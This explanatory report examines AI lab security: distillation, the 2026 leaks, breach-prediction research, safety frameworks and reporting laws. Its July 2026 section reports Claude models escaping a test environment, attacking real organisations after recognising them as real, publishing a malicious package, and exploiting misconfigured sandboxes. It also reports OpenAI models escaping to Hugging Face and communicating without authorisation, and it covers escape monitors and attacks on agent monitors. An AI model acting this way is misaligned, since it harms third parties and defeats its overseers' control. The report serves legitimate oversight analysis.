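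China rejects the accusations. In April, the Chinese embassy called similar accusations from the White House "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The American labs also have a commercial interest in accusing their rivals of copying. Still, they can see in their own logs that networks of accounts were collecting answers. It is harder to know how much this improved the rivals' models, because only the rivals know what they trained on and what else they did.

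The March source leak is more relevant to distillation than to weight theft, because it exposed Anthropic's decoy tools. But the distillation campaigns began long before March, so they evidently didn't depend on the leak. Ordinary product flaws can also help distillation. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reported that researchers had found a flaw in how OpenAI condensed long conversations. The flaw let them move intermediate reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

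### Defences at each step

A lab can't do much to stop thieves from choosing it as a target, because it has to tell customers what its models can do. Its defences have to work at the later steps, and they should work even if an intruder has read every leaked document.

Anthropic began a large effort of this kind in early April 2026, within days of the March leaks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three reasons for it: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older access controls, and its infrastructure was growing quickly. It does not list the leaks as a reason.

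Some of the measures make it harder to get in and reach the weights. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays on even when nobody needs it, so a thief who takes over any account that has it can use it immediately. Anthropic also began requiring its internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, so an intruder who controls one service can't simply send requests to another.

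Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so data can go only to destinations the company has allowed. A thief who had reached the weights would have to find or create an approved route before starting even a slow transfer. The company added more monitoring of its machines, which would give it a better chance of noticing the attempt.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the targets for returning to their old jobs. Anthropic hasn't said how many accounts lost access or how many still have it, so it's hard to say which of the attackers RAND describes would be stopped by the new defences.

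They would not necessarily have stopped the group that used Mythos Preview. Those users came in through a supplier, with a contractor's permissions, and took out only answers. Anthropic acknowledges that its spring effort overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". The consequences became clear in July, when it reported that Claude models had got into real computer systems from an outside company's test environment, which was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't. Anthropic now counts its own models among the possible attackers and has used them to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests them.

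A lab can protect a restricted model at a supplier by giving each contractor access only to named models, for a limited time, and checking the logs for attempts to use others. The members of Congress who wrote about Mythos asked for federal guidance on securing suppliers' systems and on revoking access quickly.

RAND's recommendations for protecting algorithmic insights address theft by insiders. At the third of its five security levels, staff get special permissions only when a task requires them. At the fourth, encryption separates research areas, so a spy who gets hired can learn about only one. The lab also plants "canary traps", pieces of false information that can reveal who leaked them.

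Distillation needs different defences because the thief collects the model's outputs, which the lab sells. Labs can check who their customers are, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and ban all the accounts in a group at once.

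## What a small leak shows about how well the models are guarded

The March leaks might be a reason to worry about how well Anthropic guards its models, even if no thief ever used what leaked, because a company that is careless with its announcements and source code may be just as careless with its weights.

### The inference and its premises

A leak from a misconfigured website or software release suggests that a lab also guards its models badly, but only if such leaks are more common at labs with weak security than at labs with strong security. If every lab leaks at the same rate, a leak is not evidence of weak security. The inference also fails if the lab has since fixed the weakness.

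The most doubtful premise is that the same people, habits or controls protect both the website and the model weights. At a company of Anthropic's size, the people who write announcements are probably not the ones who guard the weights. The controls also differ, since a login page on a publishing system does not protect the weights.

Habits are a more plausible link between the leaks and the security of the models. In both March leaks, files became public unless someone remembered to exclude them. Anthropic began blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default only during its hardening work that spring, so they had apparently allowed at least some traffic unless someone blocked it. This looks like the same habit in a place where it matters far more. But Anthropic hasn't described the earlier settings, and the clusters presumably had other protections.

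### How far one leak should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much evidence should change a belief. It starts with the odds that the belief is true, then multiplies them by how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be weak or strong at guarding its weights, so the odds of weakness are 1 to 1. Suppose also that 40% of weak labs have an embarrassing leak in a given year, compared with 20% of strong ones. Because a leak is twice as likely at a weak lab, one leak raises the odds of weakness to 2 to 1, or 67%. A second, independent leak doubles them again to 4 to 1, or 80%.

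Two leaks from the same lab are rarely independent. For example, a rushed product launch could cause both, and even a strong lab sometimes has to rush. Suppose that half the time, whatever caused the first leak also causes a second, however good the lab is. The rest of the time, the usual rates of 40% and 20% apply. A second leak then follows the first at 70% of weak labs (50% plus half of 40%) and 60% of strong ones (50% plus half of 20%). The second leak is only about 1.17 times as likely at a weak lab as at a strong one, so it raises the observer's estimate that the lab is weak from 67% to 70%, instead of to 80% as it would if the leaks were independent.

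| Estimate before any leak | After one leak | After two independent leaks | After two leaks that may share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 21% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 70% |
| 80% | 89% | 94% | 90% |

An observer's starting estimate of a lab's security matters at least as much as the leaks. An observer who begins by trusting the lab still thinks its security is probably strong after two leaks.

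A repeated mistake, like the second exposure of Claude Code's source code, can be stronger evidence of weak security than two unrelated mistakes. A lab with strong security should have fixed that problem within a year, so the second exposure is better evidence of weakness than the first. If a lab with weak security is four times as likely as one with strong security to let a known mistake recur, the repeat alone raises the probability that the lab's security is weak from 50% to 80%.

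A leak is direct evidence only of how carefully a lab publishes things, but these calculations treat it as direct evidence of how well the lab guards its weights. Suppose the leak rates of 40% and 20% apply instead to careless and careful publishers, and that 60% of labs that guard their weights badly are careless publishers, compared with 40% of labs that guard them well. Leaks then happen at 32% of the labs with badly guarded weights and 28% of the others. If we started out thinking a lab was 50% likely to guard its weights badly, a leak would raise that only to 53%. A leak is therefore almost no evidence of badly guarded weights unless careless publishing and careless guarding usually go together.

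### Whether visible lapses predict breaches

Researchers have studied this link at companies in general. The best-known study, *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015), tried to use only what outsiders could observe to predict which organisations would suffer a security incident.

The researchers collected 258 measurements for each organisation. Five of these covered configuration mistakes, such as invalid security certificates on websites. Most of the others tracked how much spam, phishing and hostile scanning came from the organisation's network, and how long it lasted. The researchers then matched these measurements with reports of more than 1,000 incidents from 2013 and 2014. They trained a program on the earlier incidents and tested whether it could predict the later ones.

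The program flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and 10% of those that did not. Future victims were therefore nine times as likely to be flagged as other organisations, which makes a flag much stronger evidence than the leak in the example above. But victims made up far less than 1% of all organisations. Even if they made up 1%, the program would flag 90 of the 100 victims in a group of 10,000 organisations, along with 990 of the 9,900 others, so only about one in twelve flagged organisations would have an incident.

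The configuration mistakes, which are the measurements most like Anthropic's leaks, predicted poorly on their own and were useful mainly in combination with the other data. The best single group of measurements described how an organisation's bad traffic changed over time, including how long it lasted and how often it came back. Liu and colleagues suggest that these measurements reflected how well staff responded to problems, which changes slowly.

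If the same is true of labs, Anthropic's response to the leaks may be more informative than the leaks. The company quickly removed the exposed files but was slow to fix the process that had already exposed its source code a year earlier.

Later studies also linked visible lapses to compromised computers. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used data on nearly 37,000 organisations, collected by Bitsight, which rates companies' security from the outside. Organisations with badly configured encryption, exposed services or employees who shared files over BitTorrent had more computers controlled by criminals. Together, these lapses explained about half of the variation in infection rates.

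Edwards and colleagues suggest that expired certificates and infections both come from "security immaturity", an organisation's lack of a systematic approach to security, and that the certificates don't cause the infections. This is the premise about shared habits, and their data support it for common infections. They also found signs of a link with data breaches in a small sample, but said they would need more work to confirm it.

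*Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan and published by Bitsight, compares the ratings with insurance records. It covers about 12,000 organisations between 2018 and 2021. Marsh McLennan compared each organisation's rating at the start of a year with the number of attacks that led to an insurance notice or claim during that year.

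| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with the top group |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

The yearly incident rate across all organisations was 2.35%. The top group's rate must have been lower than that, so the bottom group's was at most about 11%. So even among the worst-rated organisations, at least about 89% had no recorded incident in a given year.

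The rating companies advertise similar or larger differences. According to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026), SecurityScorecard reports that organisations with its lowest grade are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those with its highest. These companies profit when customers believe that ratings predict breaches. However, *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) also found that hospitals with low ratings had more breaches, though its estimates were very uncertain. The hospital study is closer to the Anthropic case in one respect, because many hospital breaches come from human error, such as lost records or accidental disclosures.

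It is less clear which lapses matter most. Bad website certificates were the most useful predictor among the five configuration mistakes Liu and colleagues studied, but Marsh McLennan found only a weak link between them and insurance incidents. How quickly an organisation installs security updates was a much better predictor. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, ranks update speed second only to attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could try to get in.

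Part of an organisation's attack surface comes from its size. In one study in the review, the number of websites and addresses that hosting companies managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A lab that releases software often also has more chances to make a mistake, and the leaked version of Claude Code was already number 2.1.88. A fair comparison between labs would count leaks per release, but nobody has published those figures.

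Simple comparisons can even make security look harmful. *STRisk* (2024) cites a study in which companies that invested more in security had a higher risk of a breach. Companies with more to steal tend to attract more attacks and spend more on defence. Woods and Böhme found in *SoK* that security measures do help explain who gets compromised once researchers allow for these differences in threat and exposure, especially when they use several measures together.

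### How far AI labs resemble other companies

The incidents in these studies are mostly defaced websites, infected computers and insurance claims, which often result from attacks by criminals looking for any easy victim. Stealing a frontier model's weights would probably take a skilled group or a state agency that had chosen its target. Liu and colleagues say their method isn't meant to predict highly targeted attacks, and they left out deliberate misuse by insiders.

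Outside measurements also cover only internet-facing systems. A lab should keep its weights well behind those systems, with protections that an outside scan can't detect. Most companies don't guard any one asset so differently from the rest, so a visible mistake is probably better evidence of how well an ordinary company protects its most valuable data than of how well a lab protects its weights.

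Labs use the same cloud services and free software packages as other companies, and they too depend on suppliers. The studies are therefore a reason to expect a leaky lab to have more everyday security trouble, such as stolen passwords. No one has tested whether that trouble makes theft of model weights more likely, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and no publicly known theft of weights from any of them.

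### Near misses and serious accidents

Researchers in industrial safety have argued about a similar inference for decades. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every serious workplace injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that reducing small accidents would prevent serious ones. Critics replied that nobody could check Heinrich's original records, and that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones.

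The critics' best-known example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that the plant was safe, but workers' falls and cuts have little to do with whether a tower overfills with flammable liquid. An investigation led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, criticised the company for relying on the injury rate. Earlier releases of flammable material would have been a much better warning, because they were smaller versions of the same accident.

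A smaller version of weight theft would be an event in which someone got part of the way to a model. The key that an xAI employee published and the contractors' use of Claude Mythos Preview both fit this description. The draft announcement does not fit, because opening it brought nobody closer to the weights. The source code leak is a slightly better warning because the code came from an engineering release process, though not from the systems that hold models.

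Near misses can also make people overconfident. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. When a mission survived a problem by luck, people rated the manager almost as highly as when nothing had gone wrong, and much more highly than when the same decisions ended in failure. Even if a lab is right to report after every leak that no customer data or weights escaped, it may learn too little from the mistake.

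### Blog drafts are not weights

A lab with limited time and money should guard its weights much more heavily than its blog drafts, which need to stay secret only until launch. Using the same controls for everything would either waste effort on announcements or leave the models underprotected. On this view, even a sensible lab should expect an occasional leaked draft, and such a leak isn't evidence of how well the lab guards its weights.

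Defenders of the inference can reply that attackers look for the weakest point, so a lab can't ignore the systems it considers unimportant. The unauthorized access to Mythos Preview in April is a good example. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) traces the chain of failures through several companies, including LiteLLM, which attackers had allegedly breached because of fake security credentials from its supplier Delve.

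But this reply works only when the weak point gives an attacker a way to reach something more valuable. In April, the weak points led to a working connection to a restricted model. A publishing system for web pages is no use to someone trying to steal model weights, however badly the lab has configured it, unless it contains passwords or connects to other systems. The objection is therefore strong for the draft announcement. It is weaker for Claude Code, because Anthropic had good reason to protect the source code of one of its main products and still failed to.

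### The incidents of July 2026

A better test of the inference is whether Anthropic made similar mistakes where they mattered more. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

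The tests were hacking exercises in which Claude had to find a piece of hidden information on a fictional company's network. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environment. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It identified the system as real but continued the attack. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Claude then used that company's passwords to get further into its systems. In the last run, an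 unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

The cause was very similar to those of the March leaks. Someone had left access open, others believed it was closed, and no second check caught the mistake. Anthropic later called the incidents "a failure of operational security", alongside problems with the models' behaviour, and acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". That layer was the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had confirmed that the environment was sealed, and no monitor was ready to stop a model that got out.

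Anthropic also said that its internal security "was not a contributing factor". This is plausible in a narrow sense, because the environment belonged to Irregular and the tests had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. But Anthropic chose to run the models there without their usual safeguards, wrote the inaccurate instructions, and could have monitored the runs as they happened.

Anthropic's follow-up also makes the division between internal and external security look less clear. When the company searched recent internal tests, it found several misconfigured sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, and models had made use of the mistakes. None of this led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Still, it is the best public evidence that the weakness behind the March leaks also existed inside the company, close to its models. However, this evidence is about how well Anthropic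 contains its models rather than how well it protects them from theft.

US Representative Greg Casar was harsher. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed the attacks either. Casar saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism is largely fair, since the company started looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

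### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI had no widely reported leak of plans or source code that spring, so someone who judged model security by such leaks would have trusted it more than Anthropic. But OpenAI's incident that summer was at least as serious as Anthropic's. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares how the two companies responded, and Casar's letter adds some details about what the companies knew beforehand.

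| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How the models got out | Internet access left on by mistake | A software flaw that nobody knew about |
| Whose systems they entered | Three organisations | Hugging Face |
| Early warning | First incident in April, unnoticed until July | A team noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May, but nobody escalated it |
| Effect on training | Paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks | Paused some training for two weeks |
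| New monitoring | Blocks an apparent escape, ends the task and alerts a person | Alerts staff within 30 minutes, and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time |

In its July report, Anthropic emphasises that its models used an open path while OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw, and describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. That may be reassuring about Claude's intentions, but not about Anthropic's security practice. Even a careful lab can miss a flaw that nobody knows about, whereas checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is simple. OpenAI also failed at operational security, because it didn't act on a warning it had in May.

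The absence of a leak is weak evidence too. With the invented rates from earlier, 60% of weak labs and 80% of strong ones go a year without a leak, so a year without one lowers the estimated probability that a lab is weak only from 50% to 43%.

Both companies have since added protections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that serious preventive controls "still seem to be missing". The new monitors mostly detect escape attempts and then stop them, so a lab still has to build environments that a model can't easily escape from.

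### Whether labs that disclose more only look worse

The public knows about the July incidents because Anthropic searched for them and published what it found. A lab that never searched would have had nothing to report. Suppose a careful lab has two incidents a year and detects 90% of them, while a careless one has ten and detects 10%. If both publish everything they detect, the careful lab will report nearly twice as many incidents, even though it has a fifth as many. These figures are also invented, but Liu and colleagues describe security incidents as vastly under-reported.

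In 2000, for example, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found that US airlines with more recorded non-fatal incidents tended, if anything, to have a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. Airlines that record small problems thoroughly may also be better at fixing them.

This is a good reason not to rank labs by the number of incidents they report, but it is a weaker excuse for the March leaks than for the July incidents. Outsiders discovered both leaks, so Anthropic gets no credit for candour about them. It deserves some credit for telling three organisations in July about attacks that two hadn't noticed and the third might never have discovered.

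Disclosure is most useful when it includes failures that outsiders couldn't have found. Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environment, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. The answers would be much better evidence of how safe the weights are than a leaked blog post is. According to Casar, Anthropic's reply in August addressed neither question.

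## What labs have promised on security, and who can check it

Rep. Casar could ask these questions but had no power to make Anthropic answer them. A follow-up letter from his office listed more questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether anyone had warned it beforehand and whether it could now confirm there had been no other incidents. A lab's obligations to outsiders depend on its own promises and on the law, but these do little unless somebody can check whether the lab is meeting them.

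### What the three labs promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework. All three test their models for dangerous abilities and plan stronger protection for models that reach certain thresholds. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

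| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main asset | Model weights | Model weights | Model weights |
| Attackers | Most non-state attackers, but not insiders with access to the weights | No particular grade of attacker | RAND's levels, from SL2 to SL4 |
| What triggers stronger protection | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to automate research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI | Critical levels of ability in weapons, hacking, manipulation or AI research |
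| If the protection is missing | Anthropic discloses the gap, and promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | No release at "High"; no further development at "Critical" | The company may pause release or development |

Because these promises are mainly about weights, neither March leak clearly broke any of them.

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with outside standards because it uses RAND's security levels (SLs). It recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. But it presents these as levels for the whole field, which is weaker than a promise to reach them even if other labs don't.

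OpenAI has made the firmest written promise, because it is supposed to withhold a model that lacks the required protection. However, it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos mainly because of its hacking ability, but hacking is not one of the four threats in the company's policy, as a security blogger points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026). A model could therefore become much better at hacking without triggering stronger protection for its weights. Anthropic does assess hacking in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet its legal obligations. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, that framework also covers how the company protects weights and responds to incidents.

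### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic used to promise more. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. It grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and first applied ASL-3 that month, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the aims of ASL-3 as making models harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and making their weights harder to steal.

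Anthropic also narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 was supposed to stop. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but an amendment on May 14 excluded all sophisticated insiders, according to Anthropic's record of policy updates. The company argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights.

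This reasoning fits the threat Anthropic had in mind, amateurs making biological weapons. It works less well for a model that a foreign government would want, because a single successful theft would be enough to give that government the model.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also uses "sophisticated" in an unusual way, defining sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Even an engineer as disorganised as Linwei Ding would count if the job came with that access. ASL-3 also excludes attacks by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or by about ten other groups with state-level resources. ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates.

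In October 2024, Anthropic's planned controls for ASL-3 included fake model weights to catch intruders, regular audits of cloud settings, and an end to persistent, high-privilege access to weights. The plans were not binding. In spring 2026, Anthropic was still reducing standing access to systems that held weights or customer data, so it either had not finished this work or had let the access increase again.

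On February 24, 2026, a month before the leaks, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3. The reasons Anthropic (2026) gave were that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest protections. As an example of the last problem, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that labs would probably need government help to reach SL5.

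Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. It doesn't promise to reach SL4 itself. For the biological weapons models, it promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For the models that could automate AI research, it promises security research projects, closer monitoring of its own AI development and published reports on the risks.

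Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. One is when it has a clear lead over every competitor but can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. If even one serious competitor is careless, Anthropic may not be bound by either promise.

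Anthropic defends this by arguing that if careful labs stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also argues that it could have kept the old structure by making the higher levels easy to meet, which would have defeated their purpose. Both points are reasonable, but a promise is most useful when it has become hard to keep, which is also when a lab will find the best reasons to change it. The blogger thezvi makes a similar objection in *Anthropic Risk Report* and no longer takes such documents literally, but thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release.

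### Representative Gottheimer's letter

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on April 2, two days after the source code leak. He asked the company to explain the leaks and why it had rolled back some of its safety protocols, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks*. Gottheimer wrote that Claude was "a critical part of our national security operations" and that the country would lose its competitive edge if someone replicated it. He also warned about Chinese companies distilling Claude and hackers using Mythos.

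The connection is weaker than the letter suggests. Version 3 of the policy changed the conditions under which Anthropic would hold back a model. Neither version was meant to control what went into a Claude Code release, and nobody can replicate Claude from a harness's code. Still, the source code leak was awkward for Anthropic because it came a month after the company replaced commitments with goals, and a company that asks people to judge it by its progress needs a good record of carrying out its plans.

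No reply to Gottheimer's letter appears to be public. Axios quoted only an earlier statement from Anthropic about the code leak. On the day of the letter, Anthropic published version 3.1 of the policy, which clarified that the company could pause development even when the policy didn't require it. Anthropic described the clarification as a response to readers of version 3.

### The roadmap to July 2027

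Under version 3, Anthropic sets dates for its goals in a public plan, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres and for platform security, because it was building more data centres of its own.

Anthropic has redacted parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current defences. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge for themselves in July 2027 whether Anthropic has met the goal. All full-time employees can read the full version, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress.

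Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends SL4 for the industry at that point. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but its examples do not include the general security improvements. If the early date is right, Anthropic could have such a model several months before it finishes strengthening its defences.

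A separate project explores much stricter security, including air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that initial discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. It also postponed the project's first deadline from May to September so that staff could work on the general improvements.

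By October, Anthropic was reporting that it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and measured how much they slowed people down, though it had not focused on the corresponding physical protections. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but gave no new estimate of when it could isolate its whole research network.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

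The code's security clauses require each company to name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and to protect its unreleased weights against them. ASL-3 doesn't fit this requirement well because its scope excludes the insiders best placed to steal weights.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents to the EU's AI Office. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which explicitly includes the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out. The wording leaves less serious cases open to interpretation. Even METR, a nonprofit evaluator that drew on the code and California's law to write its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), warned that the example might not fully comply with them.

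California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

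However, the law counts the theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign government could copy a frontier model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft under this clause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than California's law. It covered the theft or accidental release of weights, and unauthorised use of a model, when the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act's definitions close to California's.

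The table applies the three sets of rules to the March leaks, the contractors' unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, and a hypothetical theft of weights in which nobody has yet been hurt. It treats the New York act as if it were already in force.

| Event | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft announcement of Claude Mythos | No report | No report | No report |
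| Claude Code source | Probably no report | No report | No report |
| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | Arguable | No report | Probably no report |
| Theft of weights | Report within five days | No report unless someone dies or is injured | Probably no report unless someone dies or is injured |

The Mythos Preview case is the hardest to classify. The contractors got in with an improperly obtained key, which sounds like a cybersecurity breach, but they never reached the weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to rud.is. But The Next Web reported that they had already had access for about two weeks, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology. Regulators would have good reason to want to know about a case like this even though nobody took any weights.

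None of these rules covers the draft announcement, which makes sense because a regulator could do little with a report about it. The gap in the American laws matters more, because theft of weights can't be undone and officials may need to know about it before anyone is hurt.

The same laws may matter more through the frameworks they make companies publish. Anthropic can loosen its voluntary policy whenever its board agrees, but California can fine the company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. The company can still amend that framework, but must publish and explain any change.

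### Why outsiders can't easily check

If a lab published exactly how it protects its models, anyone could check its security, but attackers could read the details too. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a well-designed system should stay secure even if its design becomes public, but real systems have unfixed weaknesses, and a list of those would be very useful to a thief. Outsiders therefore have to trust the lab or someone who has seen its security measures.

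Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report illustrates both the extent and the limits of disclosure. The 186-page report includes an appendix on the security of weights. According to rud.is, the appendix lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave, a requirement that a second person approve access to weights, and hourly login checks for the most powerful accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six. Readers can tell that most of the controls have some weakness or exception, but not how serious those problems are.

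Anthropic's February report listed the same ten controls with only one marked redaction. The later increase in redactions might mean that the company had become more secretive, or that it was recording weaknesses more thoroughly for those who can read the full version.

Anthropic acknowledged the most important limit in August, when it said that neither it nor any other frontier developer could reliably stop sophisticated insiders or states using newly discovered chains of software flaws. It expects the problem to get harder because new data centres will give attackers more places to try and models are improving faster than defences. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as labs make distillation and other misuse more difficult.

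A lab's own account can be wrong even when the lab is trying to be honest. The August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated Claude's answers had used it without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology. About 50,000 people had this access and had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs of what they would have caught. Anthropic published its February report during this period without knowing about the gap, and later raised its estimate of the risk for that time. It found no evidence of concerning misuse in the transcripts it had kept.

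The gap was in safeguards against misuse, not in the protection of weights, but it shows why a signed statement that a control exists is weaker evidence than a test of whether it works.

### Audits, estimates and ratings

Anthropic pays outsiders to examine its cybersecurity, and it reports that these assessors are independent and that it publishes their certificates. It also requires some suppliers to have independent audits. Such certificates mainly show that a company has sensible procedures and follows them. They are useful evidence about everyday security, but they don't show whether the company could keep out an intelligence agency.

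Nobody publishes a verified RAND security level for each lab. The most specific public estimate comes from *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk (Thiergart, 2025). Thiergart thought that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind.

Thiergart called this a personal estimate and gave no scores for individual companies. Thiergart also has a stake in the issue as co-lead of a group that promotes stronger security, though that group works closely with the labs' security staff. The estimate is now a year and a half old, and Anthropic has done a lot of security work since. Anthropic's August statement about insiders and states suggests that no lab had fully reached SL4 by then.

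General safety ratings add little evidence about labs' security. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades labs in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition covered six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing, but none was specifically about protection from theft. Its graders relied on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so they were no better able than other outsiders to check the labs' security claims.

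### Evaluators inside the labs

A lab can get around this problem by showing the details to a few trusted people who can publish their conclusions. Anthropic's policy requires these reviewers to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. They see almost everything, comment on whether the redactions are reasonable, and may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

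But the policy requires a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. According to thezvi, it had not done so for the August report, though thezvi thought it should next time. Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside check of whether it has followed its own procedures, but that check does not cover whether they improved safety.

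Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The nonprofit had also seen the redacted text of an earlier report, and Anthropic (2025) had asked it whether the redactions were appropriate. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them and described the remaining weaknesses only in the unredacted August report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data.

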